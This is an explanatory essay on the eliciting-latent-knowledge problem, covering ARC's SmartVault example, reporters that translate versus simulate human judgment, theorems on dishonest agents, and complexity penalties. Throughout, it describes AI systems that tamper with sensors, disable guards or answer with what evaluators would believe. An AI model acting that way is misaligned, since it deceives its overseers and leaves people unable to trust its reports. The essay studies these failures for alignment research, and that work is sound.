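# Why full access to a model's internals did not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

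## The problem and what the overseer is given

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The task is to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical research. Other researchers had already described closely related problems under names such as "ontology identification" and "the pointers problem".

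The overseer, meaning the people who train and question the model together with their tools, can see everything that happens inside the model. A neural network is a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers that fix how the calculation runs. A large model has billions of them. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes as it turns an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. An overseer with a copy of the model can print out all of these numbers, but they come without labels for what they represent.

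### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

The main part of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch some of the forecast videos and judge how good they look. A second model learns to imitate these judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast scores highest. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for people to follow, but people only have to judge the predicted results.

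The overseers judge results by what the camera shows. A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, can produce the same forecast video as a plan that protects the real diamond. Nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe.

More cameras would help for a while, especially cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues were not satisfied with that remedy because it might fail against a system capable of defeating all the sensors at once. They also disliked the prospect of people adding sensor after sensor to protect a diamond from their own security system. On this view, even a guard who walks in and looks is a sensor, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

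Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, something in its calculation must reflect the tampering. In that sense the predictor knows about the tampering. If people could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, they could reject every plan for which the answer is "no", even without learning how the tampering worked.

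ARC adds a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language. Training could produce several quite different reporters. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities once the variables pointing to it have their values. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on some wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the first stretch of video and for the actions, calculates the probabilities of all the others, and uses them to forecast the second stretch of video. The human does something similar with a different and probably smaller net.

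ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human variable from the predictor's own variables. Suppose the human thinks of the diamond as being "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator loops over the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching human phrase. Translation is harder when the model's variables do not correspond so neatly to human concepts, a problem alignment researchers call an ontology mismatch.

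ARC fears a reporter it calls the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the predictor expects a robber to fake the camera feed and steal the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, because a person watching the video would think so. Both reporters have the same access to the predictor's activations, but the human simulator doesn't use the ones that represent the theft.

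### The terms of the problem

An appendix to the report restates all this without the vault. It begins with what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark: an architecture M with adjustable weights θ, a loss function ℒ(Mθ), and an optimisation algorithm that finds weights θ* with a low loss. The loss might score video forecasts, guesses at how people label images, or success at some task in the world. Whoever wants to solve ELK must then supply a modified architecture, M⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs as M except that it can also answer a question Q in natural language after it has produced everything else. They must also supply a way to train M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation. They may train the whole thing from scratch on a new loss, or train M first and fine-tune it afterwards. The attempt succeeds if the trained M⁺ has these properties:

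1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks it Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

The third condition does not require the reporter's answers to be true. If the predictor is wrong about something, the reporter may repeat the error, and ARC would not count that as a failure.

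Under these terms, the overseer may change the architecture and the loss, and may also feed the model's latent state, its internal summary of the situation, straight into the reporter. Christiano and colleagues write out one version in code, where the predictor is a variational autoencoder, a model that represents a scene as a list of numbers, z. One part of it estimates z from the first stretch of video and the actions. A second part estimates z again using the later video as well, and a third turns z back into video. The reporter receives the question and z. During training, a person asks a question that seems to have a clear answer and grades the reply, giving a good one a loss of zero. The overseer may then add a regulariser, a penalty that depends on how the reporter is built or how much it computes, to choose between reporters whose answers get the same grades.

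The overseer does not get correct labels for questions that people cannot judge. A human fooled by a fake diamond will label the case wrongly, so the training data are useless in the cases that matter most.

The overseer does not get unlimited computation either. Christiano and colleagues wanted the extra computation to be small, and ideally to grow more slowly than the computation needed for the benchmark itself. They reasoned that if AI systems that pick incomprehensible plans turn out to work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them, and a safe version that needed many times the computation would not remove that incentive. The computation budget also limits how much the overseer can learn. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the post that opened a contest in early 2022, ARC granted that people could eventually understand everything in the predictor, given enough time or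 enough help from AI assistants, but stipulated that they could not do so within the budget.

Finally, the overseer lacks a dictionary from the model's variables to human concepts. When ARC announced the report, it described learning this mapping as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues compare the overseer to people who live in a simulation and receive from the aliens running it the source code, a computer big enough to run it, and the renderer that turns it into video. These people have all the information there is about their world, but they would still need to find out which parts of the code correspond to a chair or a neighbour. Christiano and colleagues thought the right correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it, and that finding it could take far less time than working out the code from scratch. They did not accept this as an answer, because they could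 not describe how people would recognise a correspondence as correct. They admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist.

### Why behaviour is not enough

ARC gave the overseer access to the model's internals because it doubted that anything less would be enough. Many different reporters, including the direct translator and the human simulator, give good answers in training, and some of them will give bad answers elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues concluded that using information "beyond the behavior seems necessary" to choose between them. In its contest post, ARC said it suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, told entrants that they would probably have to "open up the black box", and held proposals that relied only on behaviour to a higher bar.

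In 2021 this was a judgment supported by informal arguments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later proved a version of it. The paper represents training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what causes what, what an agent can observe, what it decides and what it is rewarded for. An answer counts as honest if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, rewards answers that match its own best guess. The theorem applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, and when the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Under these conditions, the method may produce an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. Friedl and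 colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, and ARC's human simulator is one example.

The theorem rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. In practice, training methods always have some bias, since gradient descent finds some solutions more readily than others. A method that deliberately favours one kind of internal structure falls outside the theorem, and ARC had told people to look for methods of this kind. But there must be a reason for the method to favour the right structure, and access to the weights doesn't provide one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its environment share a single set of variables, so the choice between honest and simulating agents arises even without an ontology mismatch to make translation hard.

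### The builder-breaker game

ARC tested ideas on paper, through a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker replies with a test case, a possible world with relevant details filled in, such as how the predictor works inside and how people label the data. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training might produce instead. The builder can then press for more detail and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter. Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the breaker with another test case or the builder with another method.

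Under the worst-case standard, the method fails if it fails in any one coherent test case, however unlikely. This is why the argument relies so heavily on a toy example like the two Bayes nets. Nobody at ARC expected a trained network to be a tidy Bayes net, but a network might reason this way about some things some of the time. Christiano and colleagues also thought it would be odd for a sound method to work on messy predictors and fail on a clean one.

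*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) had described the same way of working earlier that year, and it required very little of a failure story. In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". Builders do sometimes win, at least for a time. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted everything, including people and computers, by simulating physics at the level of atoms. The story was impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of what it simulated. Christiano then revised the story so that the AI could reason about some things in a rough, high-level way and still use a model alien to humans, which brought back the original difficulty.

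Christiano and colleagues set such a severe standard mainly because they feared running out of time. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon after AI passes that level, for instance because it relied on the AI being unable to outsmart people. They worried that researchers would get no clear warning and, if progress was fast, no time to find a replacement. The standard also lets a researcher discard many ideas in the time it would take to implement one, because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will usually behave. And an algorithm that survives every failure story anyone can think of has a fair chance of working on future systems whose design nobody can foresee. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that met the standard.

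An obvious objection is that the failure stories are about unrealistic models. Christiano answered that complex minds will contain pieces that resemble the simple ones, and that he had not seen an alignment scheme that needed complexity to work. This is reasonable but leaves a gap. ARC acknowledges in its account of the method that working on paper "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Theoretical computer scientists also design for the worst case, but theirs is something they can write down in full, such as a graph that makes an algorithm slow. Nobody can do that for a failure story, because it involves a whole world. Christiano thought early cryptography was a closer parallel, since its researchers began with stories about how somebody might learn a secret and arrived at exact definitions only later.

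A counterexample in this game shows that a method can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. ARC accepted that its bad cases "may or may not come up in practice".

### Which questions count, and what counts as knowing

Because it takes so little to show that a strategy fails, the breaker could win easily by asking ambiguous questions. ARC therefore restricts the game to what it calls narrow elicitation. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake, "Is the diamond in the room?" has a clear answer. If someone replaces the diamond atom by atom with new carbon over many years, the question has no clear answer, so the breaker may not use that case as a counterexample.

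The right answer in borderline cases usually depends on why things look as they do. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly shifting fields, and a person who asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though the AI's model may contain no single object that stays the same. But if somebody has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The AI is allowed to attribute the answer to chance, since the human had no better explanation in mind. If the machines make Bob say that the capital of France is Paris, however, the AI must not claim that he said so because he learned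 it in school.

Narrow elicitation does not cover an advertisement that slowly changes what someone values by means they could never detect, and Christiano and colleagues had only a tentative plan for dealing with such manipulation. They still thought narrow answers might be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are really alive, healthy and unharmed in a predicted future, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves.

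The breaker also has to show that the model knew the right answer. ARC has no definition of knowledge, so it uses a set of informal signs. The question must concern something definite in the world, with effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and the two candidate answers must be far apart. The model must understand the words, which it can show by predicting what people would say about the matter in a wide range of hypothetical cases. Some feature of the model's calculation must reliably track the fact in question, and that tracking must lower the model's loss, both in general and on the input at hand. Suppose a forecast shows the diamond on its pedestal after a robber has carried it off, which is accurate only if somebody has tampered with the camera. If the predictor used a feature that tracks tampering to get this right, and the reporter then answers that the camera is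 untouched, the breaker has a strong case.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all these signs, and they concede that they could not test for them in an arbitrary model. They rely on human judgment instead. They argue that this is enough because every method they examined failed so plainly that the meaning of "knowledge" was never in dispute, and they do not expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. Friedl and colleagues formally define an honest answer, but only by assuming that the human's question always refers to a variable in the agent's own model of the world. Without that assumption, they write, it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

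## Training a reporter on questions humans can answer

The simplest way to use the overseer's access is to attach a reporter to the predictor's activations and train it on questions that people can already answer. Christiano and colleagues took this as their baseline. In their picture, the predictor first infers what is happening in the vault, then turns those inferences into a forecast video. The reporter is a second output stage, or "head", that takes the same inferences as input.

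To collect training data, the overseer lets a weak AI run the vault. Its plans are simple enough that people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that people notice at once. People answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The overseer has to hope that honesty on these easy questions carries over to plans chosen by a much stronger AI.

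There is some reason to expect this, because the predictor must already understand the situation to forecast the video, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight. They set aside silly failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". Such a reporter could also fit the training data, but they expected ordinary techniques such as stopping training early to get rid of it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because the labels did come from people who watched videos and drew conclusions.

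### What each reporter reads

In the Bayes-net test case, the hard part of the predictor's work is inferring the probability of every combination of values for the variables it has not observed. Drawing a random world from a Bayes net is easy, because one can start at the top and draw each variable in turn, but reasoning back from an observation requires finding what best explains it. For simplicity, one can imagine the predictor listing every possible world with its probability. A human labeler sees both stretches of video and the actions, makes the same kind of inference in a different net, and answers from the few variables relevant to the question.

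Any tampering behind the forecast shows up somewhere in the predictor's probabilities, where a reporter acting as a direct translator can find it. But the last variable the predictor computes is the forecast video itself, so a reporter can instead read only the video and reason as the person would. Internal access therefore also gives this second kind of reporter, the human simulator, the input it needs.

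Christiano and colleagues wrote out both reporters in code for a toy world based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of objects that flicker or move. The predictor assigns a probability to every history of the grid that fits the observations so far. When someone asks how likely it is that a statement q is true, the two reporters compute these sums:

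Direct translator: Σ P(w) × T(q, w)

Human simulator: Σ P(w) × H(q | o(w))

The variable w runs over the possible histories, and P(w) is the predictor's probability for each. T(q, w) is 1 if the history contains the pattern of cells that q refers to, and 0 otherwise. The term o(w) is what people would observe in that history, and H(q | o(w)) is the probability they would give to q after observing it. Both sums use P(w), which comes from inside the predictor.

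The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. Suppose the predictor assigns a 98% probability to a theft with a faked camera feed and 2% to the diamond staying put, and both would produce the same video. A person who saw this video would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe. The direct translator's probability that the diamond is safe is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1, or 2%. The human simulator's is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99, or 99%.

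### What the wrong reporter costs

Both reporters score 100% on the training data, because people judged those cases correctly. The training loss is therefore the same for both, so it doesn't push gradient descent toward either one. The difference shows when the vault's search procedure uses the reporter to choose among plans from a stronger AI. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the search considers 1,000 plans and keeps those for which the reporter's answer is that the diamond is still on the pedestal.

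| What the plan does | Number of plans | Forecast video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the diamond | 10 | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Loses the diamond and tampers undetectably | 40 | Diamond on pedestal | "No" | "Yes" |
| Loses the diamond visibly | 950 | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |

With the direct translator, the search keeps only the 10 good plans. With the human simulator, it keeps those 10 plus 40 tampering plans and cannot distinguish them, so a random pick is a tampering plan 80% of the time. A person judging the videos without a reporter would have kept the same 50, so the human simulator adds nothing. A stronger planner makes the problem worse if it is better at finding ways to tamper. With 400 tampering plans and the same 10 good ones, a random pick is a tampering plan about 98% of the time.

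The obvious remedy is to add correctly labeled cases that fool an observer to the training data, which would penalize the human simulator but not the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of getting such labels.

### A human operator who tries to fool observers

In the first, a trusted person works the vault's actuators by hand, tries to deceive other people who watch the video, and then supplies the labels. Suppose that people could discover a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera with enough effort. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and wrongly concludes that nobody has touched the camera. Encryption is a more extreme case. An operator can write and encrypt a text in moments, while an observer with the same abilities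 could need an astronomically long time to recover it.

A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some training questions wrong. The direct translator does better, although it will also get questions wrong if the operator's trick fools the predictor.

The breaker replies with a reporter that uses human concepts but is much more thorough than any human. It would check for all hundred vulnerabilities and find number 9. Perfect inference in the human's Bayes net would take far too much computation, so this reporter does the best inference it can, which is enough to match the direct translator in training. When the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will show nothing odd, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches equally thoroughly within the human net should identify it too. When the predictor fails to identify the vulnerability, the direct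 translator also gives the wrong answer.

After training, the stronger AI might exploit something no human has a concept for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack in which harmless-looking conditions corrupt the computer's memory through physics that people do not understand. The human net has no variable for this, so even a very thorough search of it would not reveal the attack, and the reporter answers that the camera is working. A human operator could have found such an attack only by luck, and would have been as surprised by the result as the observer.

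The operator's labels do add information, but only about tricks that a person could devise.

### AI-assisted science

If people lack certain concepts, they could learn them by reading, arguing and running experiments, all of which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants might speed this up enough for human understanding to keep pace with the predictor. A human operator could then use the new concepts to plan attacks and label the results.

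The assistants might be untrustworthy. Researchers had proposed several ways around this, including debate, where AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, where AI systems help a person with parts of a hard task. Very loosely, these methods train AI only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until a person can check each piece directly. Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone had yet found a safe version, but they assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would do science as well as they could and describe the results honestly.

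Their counterexample is that gradient descent may learn things with less computation than science needs. The predictor got its knowledge through a huge number of small adjustments that each slightly improved its forecasts, while people learn through changes they understand. The two processes won't necessarily reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The model that explains might well take far more computation to train. In that case the assistants run out of computation before people understand everything the predictor has learned. Training may then produce a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best picture people could reach with the available computation. Neither the people nor their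 assistants would catch it in an error during training, but it would miss any tampering that relied on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

This counterexample depends on the computation budget, because with enough extra computation the assistants might bring people up to the predictor's level. Also, whenever the builder suggests an experiment that would teach people some missing fact, the breaker can just assert that it would not. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a builder could win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they did not see how to show this.

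*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a response posted online, points out that ARC's only counterexample to debate and amplification is the amount of computation they need, and that this fits the SmartVault story badly. The owner of a diamond isn't harmed if someone else protects theirs with less computation. A sensible builder would use enough computation to keep the reporter up to the task, or would let AI systems debate which plan to carry out in the first place. This is a fair point about the story, but ARC limited computation for a reason outside it, which was the worry that developers would choose a more dangerous system that needed less computation. The post also goes too far in treating the lack of other counterexamples as good news for debate and amplification, because Christiano and colleagues had assumed from the start that the other problems would not arise.

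When a reader asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved if computation were unlimited, Christiano guessed that AI-assisted science still would not succeed, "at least not without a lot of work" to fix it, though its failures would be less obvious. People would still have only a finite amount of training data and no scheme for collecting it. They might never work out all the science, however long they deliberated. Even if the deliberation went well, AI systems pursuing their own goals might arise within it and take over. Christiano called these counterexamples "a bit of a mess" and wanted crisper ones. ARC's clean argument against AI-assisted science relies on limited computation, but nobody had a worked-out solution whose only flaw was needing too much of it.

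### Imitative generalisation and ontology mismatch

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn about the world, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative method for doing this. A learned model forecasts what people, with AI help, would predict if they adopted a given change to the human Bayes net. A search over all possible changes then looks for the one that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. The aim is to find the best net possible with the amount of compute used to train the predictor. A human with AI assistants would then use this net to operate the vault and label the videos.

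If this method worked, its labels would expose a reporter limited to what science could discover on the same budget. The method relies on the new net adding to the old one, for example by describing transistors properly while leaving "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. Or it may keep the old names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopt such a net can predict the video very well and still have no way to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

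This is ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues call finding the right correspondence between the two nets ontology identification. In the standard example, people think about solid objects and fluids, while the model might track only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find the example useful but do not expect this kind of mismatch to cause much trouble in practice, partly because scientists are good at working out how a new physical theory gives rise to the old one. A model could also be more abstract than people are. It might forecast how a society will change from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, where the model's working parts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and people would hardly recognise them as concepts. They pointed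 to the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some of the structure and computation but a good deal of it was unrecognisable.

A good translation is not always obvious. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air, or miasma, causes influenza, and an AI whose model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and people would accept only miasma as an explanation for such a cluster, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern and "miasma" is the people's word for it. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that there was no miasma, even though the people would infer that there was. ARC would not use this case as a counterexample, because the people's theory is too poor to give clear answers. But the case does show that a translator has to follow what made the human concept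 useful, not just match words to variables.

The limited computation budget is the reason for turning to imitative generalisation, but ontology mismatch would remain a problem even without that limit. Christiano and colleagues had no procedure for recognising the right correspondence, not even one far too slow to run. People can see the whole net but lack a rule for interpreting it. If they train a reporter on their own labels instead, they may get a human simulator again.

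Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The other large difficulty they saw was a predictor that runs its own learning or planning internally, which might have knowledge that a reporter trained from outside would not reach.

### When the labels contain mistakes

All these arguments assume that data labelers make no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about training on feedback, one for evaluators who make mistakes during training and one for evaluators who do not.

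The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives three measurements, such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question, and chooses an answer. A causal influence diagram represents this setup, with circles for facts about the world, squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they cannot check answers about it directly. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Changes in circumstances, such as a move to a hotter country or a jammed wind gauge, alter the probabilities of some variables. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every such change.

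Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world as it is and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches the agent's own best guess. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes give an honest but false decision because the linesmen's mistakes leave the referee short of information. A referee can also give one because of a bad model of the world, such as a false belief that accurate linesmen have taken bribes. When an agent has enough information to settle the question and is capable enough, its honest answers are also true. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, provided that the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

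Theorem 5.1 concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes, where the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a diamond is fake and 90% sure that the evaluator will call it real. The agent earns a reward of 1 for matching the evaluator and 0 otherwise, so answering "fake" earns 0.1 on average and answering "real" earns 0.9. Any agent that maximises its reward will therefore dishonestly say "real". Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator gets 5% of cases wrong in no particular pattern, the agent cannot predict which ones, so the honest answer still earns the most on average.

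Christiano and colleagues had recognised the danger in 2021. They noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described a similar problem earlier, expected data errors to cause trouble once AI became powerful enough. They gave the matter less attention for several reasons. The baseline can produce a human simulator even when the labels are perfect, so perfect labels would not be enough. And if somebody found a method that favoured the direct translator when the data were perfect, it would probably tolerate a few errors too. They also thought that there were several promising ways to reduce the errors:

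- **Penalise only clear mistakes.** For each answer, the overseer generates an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter then loses nothing when the human is merely unsure.
- **Train an AI critic.** The critic points out ways in which a human judgment might be wrong. It does no harm if people often end up undecided, as long as enough confident judgments remain.
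- **Learn from fewer examples.** If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, the method can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But some shortcuts, such as letting the reporter share weights with the predictor, might make a human simulator easier to learn.
- **Recheck suspicious examples.** If a handful of labels makes the difference between the two reporters, their unusual influence on training may give them away. People can then discard them or look at them again.

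Theorem 5.1 does not rule these measures out. It assumes that the evaluator always gives a best guess and that the agent earns a reward only for matching it, so it does not cover an evaluator who may decline to judge. It also applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward, which excludes an honest agent that loses a little reward to rare errors. A training method with some preference for honesty could still produce such an agent. The required accuracy would be high, though. Christiano and colleagues discuss an error rate of one in a billion, which would let the overseer collect a billion examples and expect about one mistake.

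### When the labels are perfect

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result for evaluators who are always right in training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer correctly labels every program in a set. The AI may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict the engineer's labels. The difference appears only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

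The proof compares two possible goals for the agent, giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers achieve both goals there. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the goals require different answers. An agent that always aims to match the evaluator therefore performs perfectly in training but answers dishonestly in that situation. A training method that does not distinguish between agents with perfect training performance may produce this one.

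According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy "depends only on agent behaviour and with certainty produces an honest agent". The theorem's condition is slightly different. It requires indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either of two agents. A method that looks only at behaviour can fail to be indifferent, because gradient descent has its own biases, and a method that uses a model's internals can still be indifferent. For example, the baseline's reporter takes the predictor's activations as input, but its loss depends only on whether the answers match the labels, so the loss does not favour reading the variables that represent tampering over reading the forecast video.

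The theorem formally defines an agent as just a rule that assigns a way of behaving to each set of circumstances, with no mention of internals. A training rule that favoured honest agents over evaluation simulators, or the reverse, would fall outside the theorem. The regularisers that ARC tried next were attempts to supply such a preference. Giving up indifference between the two is not enough by itself. Friedl and colleagues' example of a non-indifferent method keeps training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability, and an evaluation simulator can reach that level as easily as an honest agent. The theorem is about what holds "for all the developers know", so it still applies if training has a hidden bias towards honesty that they have no grounds to expect.

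A preference for honest agents would also need to accomplish less in Friedl and colleagues' setting than in ARC's. Friedl and colleagues assume there is no ontology mismatch, so the honest agent only has to look up the variable the question names. ARC's predictor may have no variable for the diamond's location, so the overseer would first need a way to decide which function of the predictor's variables counts as that location.

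## Preferring reporters that are simple, fast or read early computation

Better labels had not separated the direct translator from the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a difference in how the two reporters compute their answers. The overseer can read the reporter's weights and measure how much computation it uses. If the human simulator is more complicated or slower, or relies on different parts of the predictor, training can penalise it for that even when its answers match every training label.

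All the penalties that ARC tried enter the loss in the same way:

Total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss comes from people's grades, as before. The penalty is multiplied by a number λ (lambda), which is 0.1 in ARC's sample code, and added to the answer loss. Suppose the penalty is 2 for the direct translator and 3 for the human simulator. Both answer every training question correctly, so their total losses are 0.2 and 0.3, and training favours the translator. If λ is too large, the penalty outweighs the answer loss. A reporter that always replies "yes" and is wrong half the time might have an answer loss of 0.5 and almost no penalty. At λ = 1, its total loss would be about 0.5, while the translator's and simulator's would be 2 and 3, so training would favour the reporter that always says "yes".

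If the labels are correct, λ doesn't affect which of the two accurate reporters has the lower loss. The breaker therefore has to describe a predictor for which the human simulator gets the smaller penalty.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain the entire human model of the world, including every concept and the relations among them. It also needs a method of inference and a way to extract the video from the predictor. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. It doesn't need facts such as that thieves cut wires, because the predictor has already used them to predict what will happen. This suggests the translator is simpler.

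ARC's sample code measures a reporter's complexity as the sum of its squared weights. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this was the most realistic choice and mentioned others, such as stopping training early. They left the details open because they thought one counterexample defeated essentially all of these options.

The builder can increase the translator's advantage by limiting the reporter to questions about where diamonds are, or even to a single fixed question. The translator then needs only a few definitions, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. The overseer could still use this narrow reporter by training a general reporter and requiring it to agree with the narrow one.

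The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same, but the translator's definitions may grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. The definition of a person may be fairly short if the predictor represents solid bodies. As the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step may add another layer of translation. This growth has no obvious limit, so the translator eventually becomes more complex than the human simulator, even for a single question.

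Christiano and colleagues admitted that this story was not very realistic, and that it could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They thought other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and that translation might already be quite complex for the neural networks of 2021. They also expected the trouble to start at a larger size in a messy neural network than in a Bayes net. As a caricature, a method that worked for Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for real networks with up to 10¹², because most of a real network's parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world.

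### The Game of Life example

ARC made the argument more precise with its toy world based on John Conway's Game of Life. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

The predictor has learned these rules. People know only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by means of objects:

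| Object | Size in live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active, on 2% of steps |
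| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active, on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for things that people cannot identify. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the percentages reflect people's ignorance. People reason much like the predictor, but about histories of objects instead of cells. They can answer questions such as how many E's a rectangle will contain at step 95.

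Each familiar object is a particular pattern of cells. D, for example, is the pattern players of the game call a glider. The direct translator therefore needs a list of these patterns, while the human simulator needs the people's theory of objects, which it applies to the cell counts.

The other parts of both programs are small, so their complexity depends on the list of patterns and the theory of objects. The list for the objects in the table is short, at a few dozen live cells. But the same theory could describe much larger objects. A huge spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) may still be "a thing that moves diagonally at speed 1". Christiano and colleagues assumed that the theory grows more slowly than the number of cells in the objects, while the list grows in proportion to it.

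An invented example shows how the translator loses its advantage in simplicity as objects get larger. Suppose people recognise six types of object, each a pattern of n cells, and the translator uses one bit per cell to record whether it is alive, so its list of patterns takes 6n bits. Suppose also that the human simulator needs 60,000 bits for the human theory, whatever the size of the objects. With patterns of 100 cells, the translator needs only 600 bits. At 10,000 cells the two are equal, and at a million cells the translator needs 6 million bits, a hundred times as many as the human simulator. If the translator answers questions about only one type of object, it needs n bits, so the two are equal at 60,000 cells. Narrower questions therefore raise the size at which the translator loses its advantage, but it still loses it for large enough objects.

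The calculation assumes that the shortest way to describe the patterns is to list their cells. A large object made of one small motif repeated many times might still have a short definition, but the worst-case standard allows the breaker to choose objects without such regularity.

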